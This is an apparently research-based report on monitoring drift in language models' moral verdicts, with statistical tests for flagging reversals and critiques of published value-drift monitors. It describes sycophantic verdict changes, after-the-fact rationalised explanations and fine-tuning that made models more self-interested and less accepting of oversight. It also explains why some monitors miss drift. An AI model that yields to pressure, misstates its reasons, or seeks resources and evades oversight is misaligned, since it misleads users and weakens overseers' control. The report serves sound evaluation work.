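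A model that answers each question in a new conversation can't compare its verdict with earlier ones. A tester can present two cases together and ask whether they differ in any way that matters. If the model then revises a verdict, it may have recognized the inconsistency, or it may have yielded to the challenge. To find out which, the tester can also claim that the model's verdicts are inconsistent on two cases that clearly differ in a way that matters. If the model revises a verdict there too, it is probably being sycophantic.

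### How often people change their answers

People also reverse their moral verdicts without any evident reason. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered. People departed from their own usual answer around 10 to 18 per cent of the time on controversial comparisons, but only about 1 per cent of the time on those where nearly everyone agreed. The paper's two studies were small, with 19 and 52 people in the analysis.

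A noise floor for the same people would be higher, because someone who departs from their usual answer 14 per cent of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24 per cent of the time.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of these reversals. In the larger study, people took longer to give answers that departed from their usual choice. Their answers were also less stable when the features they cared about, taken together, barely favored one patient over the other.

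Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found similar rates for a different kind of case. They asked 288 people twice, about a week apart, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. Ten per cent moved to the opposite side of the scale when the case involved pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railway carriage, and 20 per cent did when it involved diverting poisonous gas from five workers towards one.

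Some of these people might have thought of a good argument during the week. Rehren's thesis tests this with a third round of questions, assuming that people who change their minds for a reason will usually keep the new verdict. It concludes that reasons do not easily explain the changes. Persistence would be a poor test for a language model, however, because a change to its weights lasts until the next update whether or not there was a reason for it. A lasting reversal is therefore evidence against chance, but not evidence of a reason.

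Keswani and colleagues repeated the kidney experiment on a larger scale, with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. The participants changed their answers to repeated scenarios 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and some relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers, or they may have grown tired, which would probably make the earlier answers a better guide. The choices fit both explanations, so the researchers conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well.

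The study also trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. One kind of model trained on a single person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for people who were stable in both respects. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random wavering. But for the unstable group, errors also grew with time since training in three of four comparisons, which suggests some of these people's views had shifted.

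Unstable human answers could also cause reversals in a language model. If a developer retrains a model on new judgements, with only one or two per scenario, some labels on hard cases may differ from last time merely because people answered on a different day. The retrained model could then reverse a verdict even though no one had a reason to answer differently. Collecting many judgements per scenario would reduce this risk.

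The human results suggest a strict standard for clear cases. People almost never change their answers on these, so a model's reversals are hard to excuse. On controversial cases, a model whose single answers vary about as much as a person's does no worse than people. But that is a low standard, since people object to arbitrary changes in one another's moral judgements even though they make such changes themselves. A model's reversal also affects more people. If one senior nurse changes her mind for no reason, her colleagues' advice stays the same, but a reversal in a shared assistant changes the advice to everyone who uses it. It is therefore reasonable to ask for a justification whenever a model's stance on a scenario shifts substantially, even if individual people are no steadier.

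### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the model for a justification may not reveal why its verdict changed. If the provider has replaced the model since March, the September model is explaining advice that another model gave. Even with the same weights, a model in a new conversation has no record of how it reached its earlier verdict and can only write a plausible explanation. It may also fit the explanation to the user's view, as in moral deliberative sycophancy.

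The kind of reason a model gives depends partly on whether it reasons before deciding or explains its decision afterwards. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested this with 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car can save only one of two groups. A second model sorted the reasons into consequentialist ones, such as saving more lives, and deontological ones, such as treating everyone equally. The researchers subtracted the deontological share from the consequentialist share, so a score of 0 means an even balance and 1 means only consequentialist reasons.

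| | Reasoning before the decision | Explanation after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons (−1 to 1) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Preference for saving the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The paper describes the reasoning before a decision as deontological and the explanations afterwards as consequentialist. On these averages, the earlier reasoning is almost evenly balanced between the two and leans towards deontology only compared with the later explanations. The decisions also changed, so the two sets of reasons do not always support the same choices. The models saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first, even though they appealed less to consequences.

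Reasons given before the decision were also more closely related to it than reasons given afterwards. How often a model cited a particular reason beforehand was generally a better guide to how often it saved the larger group. A tester should therefore prefer reasoning written before the verdict, though Samway and colleagues warn that even this may not show what the answer was based on.

People's explanations have a similar weakness. In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues studied people who condemn a taboo act, such as consensual incest in a story that rules out any harm. People will often endorse a reason for their judgement if a researcher offers one. McHugh and colleagues argue that a person whose judgement really rests on harm should endorse that reason, mention it unprompted, and apply it in other situations. Few participants did all three.

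### Removing the cited reason

The counterfactual test checks whether a cited reason affects the verdict. Suppose a model recommends silence about the multivitamin in 70 per cent of its replies and cites the colleague's clean record. The tester changes the record so that the colleague has made the same slip twice before, keeps everything else the same, and asks again. If the model recommends silence in only 20 per cent of the new replies, the record affects the verdict, but if the figure is 68 per cent, the model would have given much the same advice without the clean record.

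Removing a real reason may not change the model's judgement if another reason, such as the absence of harm, is sufficient by itself. The tester should therefore also try removing both together. Stating the opposite of the cited reason is usually better than deleting it, because if the question doesn't mention a person's record, for example, the model may assume it is clean. The tester can compare the results with those of an irrelevant edit of similar length.

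To explain a reversal, a reason must account for the change between the two dates, not just the latest verdict. Suppose the model recommended reporting the harmless error 80 per cent of the time in March and 30 per cent in September, and now gives the absence of harm as its reason. The tester also has results for a version in which the patient fell ill.

| | March | September, if harm now matters more | September, if it does not |
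|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Patient fell ill | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Effect of harm | 10 points | 60 points | 10 points |

In the middle column, the model now gives harm much more weight, which fits its explanation. In the last column, it is now less willing to recommend a report whether or not there was harm, so the absence of harm cannot explain the reversal. The tester can make this comparison only if someone asked the model about both versions in March or can still run the March model.

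Passing the test shows that the stated reason caused the reversal, but not that it justifies the reversal. A model that recommended silence only when the colleague was called Sam would pass if it gave the name as its reason. It would also pass the generality test if it treated every Sam the same way. Someone still has to judge that a colleague's name is morally irrelevant.

### Hard cases

Moral progress complicates the definition because a model may reach a better verdict without any stated reason. Suppose a model advises nurses in March not to tell patients about minor errors, and in September advises them to disclose such errors. The reversal is explained if the developer announced that the model would give more weight to patients' right to know, and the model's advice about test results changed in the same direction. Without such evidence, the reversal is unexplained, even if the new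 advice is better.

That classification is defensible because an unexplained reversal can still be right. Reviewers may find good arguments for openness and keep the new verdict. These arguments would justify the verdict but would not show that the model will follow the same reasoning in other cases, or that its next version will not return to the old verdict.

A company can openly change a model's principles by publishing a revised specification, the document that sets out how the model should behave. The revision explains a reversal only if it is specific enough to bear on the case. A new instruction to "be more helpful" would fit a reversal in either direction, so it explains neither. A secret revision doesn't count, because users can't assess a principle they have never seen. A published principle can still be wrong. If a company announced that its assistant would discourage error reports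 to protect hospitals from lawsuits, users would know where the reversal came from, but the principle would need defending before it could justify the new advice.

In a near-tie, the most common verdict can change when the share of replies recommending a report drops from 52 to 48 per cent. A shift this small can be statistically significant if the tester repeats the question often enough, but no moral reason could be precise enough to explain four percentage points. A drop from 95 to 5 per cent does call for a reason, even if people find the case evenly balanced, because the model has gone from telling almost every nurse to report to telling almost every nurse not to.

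When two verdicts are both defensible, a model can switch between them without having been wrong either time. Some legal disputes also have more than one defensible outcome. A court makes no error in choosing one of them, but its choice binds later courts. A developer might likewise have good reason to keep a model to one verdict, so that nurses on the same ward can expect the same advice. Switching would then need a reason, though a modest one might be enough, such as matching the hospital's own policy.

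## How a temporal-consistency check works

A temporal-consistency check gives a model the same set of scenarios on two or more dates and flags verdicts that have changed by more than chance would explain. Systems such as the one in *The Moral Consistency Pipeline* (2025) are meant to track moral answers over time, but there is no established standard for doing so. The procedure below combines published methods, most of them developed for exam questions, safety tests or product monitoring. The closest precedent is Kaplan's method for measuring changes in traits such as self-interest, which Kaplan tried on two small open models.

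1. Choose scenarios, including clear cases and near-ties.
2. Write several wordings of each, and a matched case that differs in one morally relevant fact.
3. Record the model version, the settings and the date.
4. Ask each question many times to establish a baseline.
5. Repeat the battery later under the same conditions.
6. Compare the results scenario by scenario.
7. Flag changes that are both large and unlikely to be chance.
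8. Have people review each flag.

### Building the battery

Almost any reversal on a clear case, such as whether a nurse may hide a fatal insulin overdose, is alarming. Near-ties, such as the missed multivitamin, respond to smaller changes in the model, so they detect drift better but produce more verdict changes that mean little. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, because they add cost without helping to detect a change. This suits their purpose of finding out whether making a model cheaper to run has lowered its accuracy. A moral battery without clear cases would also be cheaper, but it could miss the most harmful reversals.

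Suppose a scenario describes a nurse who doesn't report a missed multivitamin, and the verdict is either "wrong" or "acceptable". The tester could ask whether this is wrong and whether it is acceptable, listing "yes" first in one version of each question and "no" first in the other. Asking each of these four wordings five times gives 20 answers. If the model's tendency to say "yes" or to pick the first option changes between test dates, the change will push two wordings towards "wrong" and two towards "acceptable", so the total number of "wrong" verdicts will change little.

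The matched case might add that the patient fell ill. This case belongs in the baseline too, so that reviewers can later check a claim that the model now gives more weight to harm.

Some scenarios should stay private, in case a developer trains on the published ones, deliberately or not.

### Recording the conditions and the baseline

Huang treats the model version, the request settings and the serving date as part of what a test measures. The record should also include the system instructions, the interface and the full text of every reply, so that a better scorer can score them again later.

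The reasoning setting also affects the results, and Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan compared a model trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful with one trained only on correct advice, using questions about self-interest. The harmful-advice model's rate of acceptable answers was 30.4 points lower with reasoning off and 1.2 points lower, which is within the noise, with reasoning on.

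Setting the temperature to zero to remove chance variation is a mistake. If a model's probability of answering "wrong" at temperature 1 falls from 52 to 48 per cent, the model has hardly changed, but at temperature zero it would go from nearly always answering "wrong" to nearly always answering "acceptable". Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose and recommends asking the question more times instead.

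A baseline should include repeats on one day and on several days, because a single session can mislead in either direction. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that the same version of GPT-4o answered "yes" to an identical trolley question 30.3 per cent of the time on 5 March and 14 per cent on 14 March, though the share was steady within each session. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a model asked to rank the same items a day later reproduced only 78 of 100 rankings exactly. The researchers called this overnight drift, but when they repeated the requests within a single day, about 80 per cent matched, the same as across days.

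Kaplan also runs a null test, sampling the same model twice to check that the measured difference is close to zero. Across 40 model configurations, the 95 per cent interval for self-interest excluded zero twice, as chance would predict. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that researchers re-sent their prompts after a month and found that 2 of 41 comparisons had changed, again about what chance would produce. But in an earlier check, one model's answers to identical prompts had shifted by 29 points, and the researchers had to collect that model's data again.

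### Judging whether two scenarios are alike

Repeating a scenario word for word gives the safest comparison. A tester who instead uses private replacement scenarios or real user questions needs a way to decide whether two different scenarios are similar enough to compare.

Software often does this with embeddings. An embedding represents a text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Texts on the same topic usually score high. Sauter and Schirmer used this measure to check that their rewritten dilemmas kept the originals' meaning. The average similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random pairs. This result is good evidence that the rewrites kept the same topic, but much weaker evidence that they kept every morally relevant fact.

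Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a guard that was supposed to flag rewrites that changed the meaning of an instruction. It raised an alarm only if the similarity between the original and the rewrite fell below 0.60. An instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness scored 0.96 against an instruction to administer it. The guard approved every rewrite, including all 56 that changed the meaning and all 15 that were faithful.

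Changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. In such cases, a similarity measure that depends heavily on shared words will rate the reversal as closer to the original than the paraphrase. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports an example in which negating a sentence about research grants raised its similarity to a nearly identical sentence from 0.96 to 0.98.

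Embeddings can sometimes distinguish a paraphrase from a reversal. When Frias held the overlap in wording fixed, the two best of nine configurations ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79 to 90 per cent of the time. But the best cut-off varied with the wording, and simple fixes did no better than chance on new texts. Embeddings are therefore useful for finding candidate matches among thousands of questions, but not for approving those matches.

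A language model can help compare candidates, but it may miss a word that changes the moral judgement. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed "shame" to "shave" in "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". People's average rating went from −2.94, clearly immoral, to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. Newer models may do better, but a tester should measure that before relying on them.

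People should make the final decision about whether cases match, without seeing the model's verdicts. Two reviewers can separately list who acts, who is affected, how serious and how likely the harm is, what the agent intends, who consented, and what duties and alternatives the agent has. They should take special care over who bears the harm. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* uses pairs of scenarios that differ only in this respect, such as driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt and a version where only the driver is at risk. If the reviewers' lists differ, they have to decide whether the difference matters morally, because a similarity score can't determine that.

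The tester should then put both scenarios to the model on the same date. If the model already judges the conduct in one scenario wrong 90 per cent of the time and in the other 50 per cent, using the first in March and the second in September would produce a false reversal.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 scenarios, 20 times each, in March and again in September. For one scenario, the number of "wrong" verdicts falls from 19 to 5.

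Fisher's exact test shows how surprising this is if nothing has changed. The 40 replies include 24 "wrong" verdicts. If the dates made no difference, any division of the replies into two groups of 20 would be equally likely, and there are 137,846,528,820 such divisions. In 690,690 of them March gets at least 19 of the "wrong" verdicts, and in another 690,690 September does. The probability of a split at least this uneven is therefore

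$$p = \frac{2 \times 690{,}690}{137{,}846{,}528{,}820} \approx 0.00001.$$

With 200 scenarios, the usual 5 per cent threshold is too lax. For an unchanged model, it would produce up to 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms per round on average. Fisher's test is conservative with samples this small, so the real average would be about five at most. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the battery at or below 5 per cent.

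| "Wrong" in March | "Wrong" in September | p | Flagged at 0.00025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.0004 | No |
| 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.11 | No |
| 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.0004 | No |

The fall from 14 to 8 reverses the majority verdict, but an unchanged model could easily produce it. If the model's rate of "wrong" verdicts had really dropped from 70 to 40 per cent, the tester would need about 115 samples on each date to have an 80 per cent chance of flagging the change.

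The last row shows a weakness of the design. If a model is evenly split in March, the check can't flag any September result, even a unanimous one. For near-ties, the tester therefore has to take more than 20 samples or judge the cases as a group.

By the same arithmetic, a fall from 20 "wrong" verdicts to 10 on the fatal overdose would also go unflagged, though half of the nurses would be told that hiding it is acceptable. A larger baseline makes such changes easier to detect. If all of 100 replies in March had been "wrong", 5 "acceptable" verdicts out of 20 in September would give a p of about 0.00008 and raise a flag. On a case this clear, a tester could also review every "acceptable" verdict, even without a flag.

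Verdicts may have changed even when the check raises no flag, so Kaplan reports an upper limit on the size of any undetected change. For example, if all 20 September replies to a scenario are "wrong", the true rate of "acceptable" verdicts could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Paraphrases and paired comparisons

A tester may also want to know whether the model has become more lenient across the whole battery. If each of the 200 scenarios has six wordings, the battery contains 1,200 questions. A change in the model's view of one scenario will probably affect its answers to all six wordings, so the answers are not independent. In Kaplan's data, the correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At that level, the 1,200 questions would provide about as much information as 400 independent ones.

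The usual remedy is to treat the scenario as the unit of analysis, for instance by resampling whole scenarios when calculating the margin of error. Miller found that ignoring such clusters made the standard error on one reading test about three times too small. Extra wordings still help to separate the model's stance from its reaction to a phrase. If a drop in verdicts of "wrong" comes from only two of a scenario's four wordings, the model may have changed how it responds to those wordings rather than its stance.

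Extra repeats help less with the battery's average than with a single scenario. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice reduced the variance of the average by a third and asking six times reduced it by five-ninths, but no number of repeats could reduce it by more than two-thirds. Adding scenarios is a better way to make the average more precise.

Comparing each scenario with itself makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the model's majority verdict is "wrong" on 120 of the 200 scenarios in March and on 104 in September. If the tester treats these as two unrelated samples, p is about 0.11. But suppose 20 verdicts went from "wrong" to "acceptable" and only 4 went the other way. McNemar's test uses only these 24 flips, because the 176 unchanged verdicts give no information about the direction of change. If the model had not changed, each flip would be equally likely to go either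 way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would be about 0.0015. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, in a typical comparison of a model with a cheaper version of itself, ignoring the pairing would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

However, McNemar's test can miss changes because equal numbers of flips in opposite directions cancel out. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two generations of Qwen models on 2,000 exam questions. Performance improved on 306 questions and worsened on 254, but average accuracy rose by only 2.8 points.

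In a second pair of models, Cacioli compared single runs with ten samples per question. Of 329 questions whose result differed between single runs, 83 showed no reliable change over the ten samples. The single runs missed 179 of the 425 changes found by repeated sampling. These counts depend on Cacioli's rule, which for this pair treats a change of two answers in ten as reliable on any question. An unchanged model with a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly would show such a change about half the time, so the rule is much too lenient when answers are almost evenly split. Fisher's test avoids this problem because it accounts for how evenly the answers are split.

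### Catching slow drift

A model may also change gradually. Suppose the number of "wrong" verdicts on a scenario falls by one every two months, from 18 of 20 to 17, then 16, and so on. Consecutive months never differ by more than one verdict, so comparing each month with the last will never flag the change.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small departures from the baseline. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) presents the monitoring of language models as the same kind of problem, in which a quicker alarm has to be traded against more false ones. To detect a fall, the tester calculates

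$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + (m - x_t) - k\big),$$

where $m$ is the baseline count, $x_t$ is the count in month $t$, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and raises an alarm when it passes a limit $h$. With $m = 18$, $k = 1$ and $h = 8$, the drift above produces these values.

| Month | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" verdicts | 18, 18, 17, 17 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
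| $S_t$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The alarm comes in month 9, when the count is 14. Comparing 14 directly with the baseline of 18 gives a p-value of about 0.24. At the threshold of 0.00025, a direct comparison would raise a flag only when the count reached 6, in month 25. Real counts would fluctuate around this trend, so the delay would vary.

CUSUM also adds up errors in the baseline. If the true average is 16 "wrong" verdicts, the first sample has about a one in five chance of containing 18 or more. If it does, the sum will rise by roughly one a month and raise an alarm within a year, even though the model has not changed. The limit also has to be higher for 200 scenarios than for one, and a limit set for one model may not suit another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM rule tuned on GPT-4o-mini detected planted drift in only 6 of 18 conversations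 with one other model and 1 of 18 with another.

Repeating an ordinary test after every new result causes too many false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, did this at the 5 per cent level and got a false alarm in 75 per cent of data streams in which nothing had changed. In Li's alternative, the tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and places bets on each new result that would be fair if nothing had changed. If nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20, however often the tester looks. A method related to CUSUM also kept false alarms within its limit in Li's experiments, but it detected one real change only 8 per cent of the time.

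### Reviewing a flag

A flag means that a verdict has probably changed. The reviewer then works through the following decision tree from the top.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the change disappear in fresh samples? | Close the flag as noise | Go to 2 |
| 2. Did the tester's own conditions or scoring change? | Correct them and repeat the test | Go to 3 |
| 3. Is there a morally relevant difference between the cases, or new information that reached the model? | Explained, if the reason accounts for the change | Go to 4 |
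| 4. Had the developer openly adopted a change of principle that covers the case? | Explained, if verdicts on other cases fit it | Unexplained reversal |

New September samples alone are not enough to confirm a flag, because if the March sample was unusual, the gap will appear again. The March model may no longer be available to sample again. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) used eight model services, four of which closed within ten weeks. A tester should therefore collect two sets of baseline answers in March and save one for confirming flags.

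The second question covers changes such as a new system instruction, a different interface or a new version of the model that scores the replies. Li detects a changed scorer by having it regularly rescore a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. The model being tested cannot affect those items, so if their scores shift, the scorer has changed. In Li's experiments, this identified a switch to another scoring model in all 60 runs. In a moral battery, the tester can also have the current scorer rescore the stored March replies.

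The review should continue even if the provider changed its serving software or replaced the model without announcing it, because nurses are still getting the new advice. Kaplan's readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so server variation could explain a small difference but not a fall from 19 to 5.

The third and fourth questions both ask for a justification, and reviewers should put any proposed reason through the generality and counterfactual tests.

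### False alarms and missed reversals

A false alarm takes up reviewers' time and can lead a hospital to withdraw a sound model, and people who see many false alarms may stop taking flags seriously. If the check misses a reversal, every nurse who asks may get worse advice until someone notices. A sensible threshold therefore depends on the scenario.

The tester can divide the 5 per cent allowance unevenly among the scenarios. If 20 grave scenarios share 4 per cent, each has a threshold of 0.002, and the other 180 share 1 per cent, with a threshold of about 0.00006 each. The overall chance of a false alarm is still at most 5 per cent. The check would then flag a grave scenario if its count fell from 20 to 11, whereas under equal thresholds the count would have to fall to 9.

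Another approach is to screen at 5 per cent and then repeat the test on new September samples and the reserved March set. An unchanged model would produce at most ten flags on average in the first test, and at most one in 20 of those would be flagged again in the second. That leaves an average of at most half a false alarm after both tests, which is more than Bonferroni allows, but the check would miss fewer moderate reversals.

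A flag should also require a change to be large enough to matter, not just statistically significant. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applies a rule of this kind to models' word probabilities, counting a shift only if it is large both in absolute terms and relative to the service's past variation.

The response to a flag should depend on the review and the stakes. For a serious reversal, a hospital might send such questions to a senior nurse during the review, and return to the earlier version if the provider still offers it. For an unexplained reversal on a trivial near-tie, telling the provider and watching the scenario more closely may be enough. Retraining the model to restore its March verdict should not be automatic, since the new verdict may be better. If reviewers keep the new verdict, they should record their reasons and collect a new baseline. They should also keep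 the old baseline so that a series of small, accepted changes does not go unnoticed.

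## Monitoring systems and what they detect

Several researchers have published systems that monitor an AI model's values and warn when they drift. A hospital whose nurses rely on an assistant needs a more specific warning that the model's verdict on a particular scenario has changed between two dates, by more than chance would explain and for no good reason. Whether a system can give that warning depends on what it measures, how it turns the measurements into an alarm, and what its developers tested it on.

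### The Moral Consistency Pipeline

*The Moral Consistency Pipeline* describes software that tests models without a fixed set of questions. The software writes an ethical scenario, gives it to the models, scores their replies, and uses the scores to decide what kinds of scenario to write next. In the published experiment, it generated 500 scenarios about fairness, privacy, transparency, coercion and alignment for GPT-4-Turbo and a DeepSeek model.

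Each reply gets three scores between 0 and 1. Lexical integrity concerns the wording, such as biased or degraded language. Semantic safety falls as the reply becomes more toxic. The third score is called reasoning coherence. The composite is

$$R = 0.3\,s_{\text{lexical}} + 0.35\,s_{\text{safety}} + 0.35\,s_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

Despite its name, reasoning coherence is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the reply, so it mostly measures whether the reply stays on topic. A reply telling the nurse to report the missed multivitamin and one telling her to let it go would probably get similar scores, because both are about nurses, vitamins and error reports. The other two components don't record the verdict either, so a model could reverse its advice on every scenario with little effect on its composite score.

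The published results also do not fit the formula. The system calculates semantic safety as $1 - \sigma(0.85 \times \text{toxicity})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which equals 0.5 at zero. Unless toxicity can be negative, even a harmless reply gets only 0.5 for safety, and the highest possible composite is 0.3 + 0.175 + 0.35 = 0.825. The paper reports "ethical scores" of up to 1.00, which must come from another calculation.

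To measure change, the pipeline averages the composite over all scenarios to get an index, ECI, and compares the index between one cycle of the loop and the next. If $E_t$ is the index in cycle $t$, temporal stability over $T$ cycles is one minus the average change between neighbouring cycles:

$$S = 1 - \frac{|E_2 - E_1| + |E_3 - E_2| + \dots + |E_T - E_{T-1}|}{T-1}.$$

Suppose there are two scenarios and their scores swap.

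| | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Scenario B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| ECI | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both scores changed by 0.4, but the index has not moved, so temporal stability is 1, the best possible value. Measuring each scenario's change before averaging would give 0.6 instead. This fix requires the same scenarios in both cycles, but the pipeline keeps changing them.

The formula also understates slow drift. If the index fell from 0.9 to 0.4 by 0.01 per cycle, temporal stability would still be 0.99, because the formula averages the changes between consecutive cycles and leaves out the difference between the first cycle and the last.

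The paper gives no value for this measure. Its claim that moral reasoning is stable over time is based on a correlation of −0.06 between the ethical score and response latency, the time a model takes to reply. A correlation near zero means that slower replies scored about the same as faster ones, but it does not show whether the same question would get the same answer next month. The researchers also kept latency between 0.6 and 1.0 seconds, so it varied too little to reveal much about its relationship with the score.

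Two other results are less relevant than they sound. The paper reports moral consistency above 92 per cent for both models, but this figure is one minus the standard deviation of scores across different scenarios, so a model that scored only 0.3 on every scenario would reach 100 per cent. The negative correlation between ethics and toxicity (−0.81) also results partly from how the scores are defined if the ethical score resembles the composite, which already penalizes toxicity.

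The loop could still help a tester find scenarios that nobody had thought of. The tester would then have to put those scenarios in a fixed battery, record the model's verdicts, and ask the model the same questions again later.

### The Moral Anchor System

Ravindran (2025), in *Moral Anchor System*, proposes a monitor for AI agents with three parts: a drift detector, a forecaster and a dashboard for human reviewers. The detector describes the agent's values at time $t$ by three numbers, $v_t$, for how strongly it pursues its goal, how much empathy it shows and how closely it follows rules. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so the detector keeps a probability distribution over them, $B_t$, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action $a_t$ and observation $o_t$:

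$$B_t(v_t) = \eta\, P(o_t \mid v_t)\int P(v_t \mid v_{t-1}, a_t)\, B_{t-1}(v_{t-1})\, dv_{t-1}.$$

The integral carries the previous belief forward, allowing for possible changes in the agent's values. The term before it gives more weight to values that would make the latest observation likely, and $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if an assistant suddenly advised a nurse to hide an error, the estimated probability of low rule-following would rise.

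The detector raises an alert when the entropy of this distribution rises above a threshold. But entropy measures the detector's uncertainty, which can stay low while an agent's values drift. If the evidence showed beyond doubt that the agent no longer followed rules, entropy would be low and the detector would raise no alert.

The forecaster is an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. It takes the last 50 belief states, predicts the next five, and issues an alert if the predicted uncertainty is too high. On the dashboard, people can override the agent, adjust the settings and dismiss alerts. After three dismissals in a row, the system raises its threshold and retrains the forecaster on the reviewers' labels.

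Ravindran hypothesized that the system would reduce drift incidents by at least 80 per cent, and the abstract says that simulations validated this. The simulated agents were learning to cross a five-by-five maze. Each kept a table rating every move from every square, and Ravindran simulated drift by adding noise to the table. The experiment did not involve a language model or moral verdicts.

Even in the maze, the reported reduction was only 64 to 73 per cent. This figure is also the share of drifted steps on which the system raised an alert, so it measures detection and doesn't show how much drift was prevented.

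The system also raised alerts on 55 to 59 per cent of the normal steps. If 50 of 1,000 steps were drifted, the system at its best setting would raise about 36 correct alerts and 532 false ones, so only about 6 per cent of its alerts would be correct. Random alerts on 56 per cent of steps would catch 56 per cent of the drift, compared with the system's 73 per cent. When Ravindran injected drift more often, the system's advantage over random alerts shrank to 6 or 7 percentage points.

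These results rule out the 85 per cent detection accuracy given in the abstract, if accuracy means the share of steps classified correctly. The system was right on 73 per cent of drifted steps and 44 per cent of normal ones, so its accuracy on any mixture of the two must lie between those figures. The abstract also gives a false positive rate of 0.08 after adaptation, but every configuration in the results table averages 0.55 or higher.

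Raising the alert threshold after three dismissals in a row, to reduce false alarms, could make monitoring worse because each rise makes real drift easier to miss. If 94 per cent of alerts are false, careful reviewers will often dismiss three in a row and trigger a rise.

### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how much quality models lose when engineers make them cheaper to run. Kaplan treats a test for drift like a laboratory scale, which must give the same reading for the same object and the right reading for a known weight.

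Each question in the instrument tests one disposition, such as whether the model would accept being stopped by its operator. Thirty questions concern self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks resources or access that its task does not need, and another 30 concern acceptance of human oversight. A second model rewrites each of these questions in six ways. The instrument also includes 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, which are not paraphrased. A separate model classifies each reply as aligned or not, and hedged replies count as not aligned. On replies that took a clear position, the classifier agreed with two reviewers 96 per cent of the time, though one reviewer was an AI assistant.

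Kaplan's null test checks that the instrument reads zero when there is no drift. To check that it also detects real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions, with a known share of the correct answers replaced by subtly harmful ones. Training on this mix can cause emergent misalignment.

Kaplan compared each model with a copy trained only on the correct answers, because even harmless fine-tuning can change behaviour. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

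The table shows the change in the rate of aligned answers about self-interest, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

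With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable drift until 90 per cent of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same trained models drifted further at every dose of harmful answers, although the change at 25 per cent was within the noise. Their medical advice followed the same pattern. At the 75 per cent dose, Qwen gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42 per cent with it off.

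In a separate run at the 75 per cent dose, allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, reducing it from 21 points to 5, even though the limit usually cut the model off before it had finished. When Kaplan filled the reasoning phase with repeated dots instead, the drift seemed to shrink by about a third, but that result is less certain.

The model's reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it was apparently not planning to misbehave and then covering it up. Kaplan suggests that the harmful training may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning first, because the training examples contained no reasoning. Reasoning may also allow the model's earlier safety training to take effect again. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help test the first explanation, but Kaplan has not done this.

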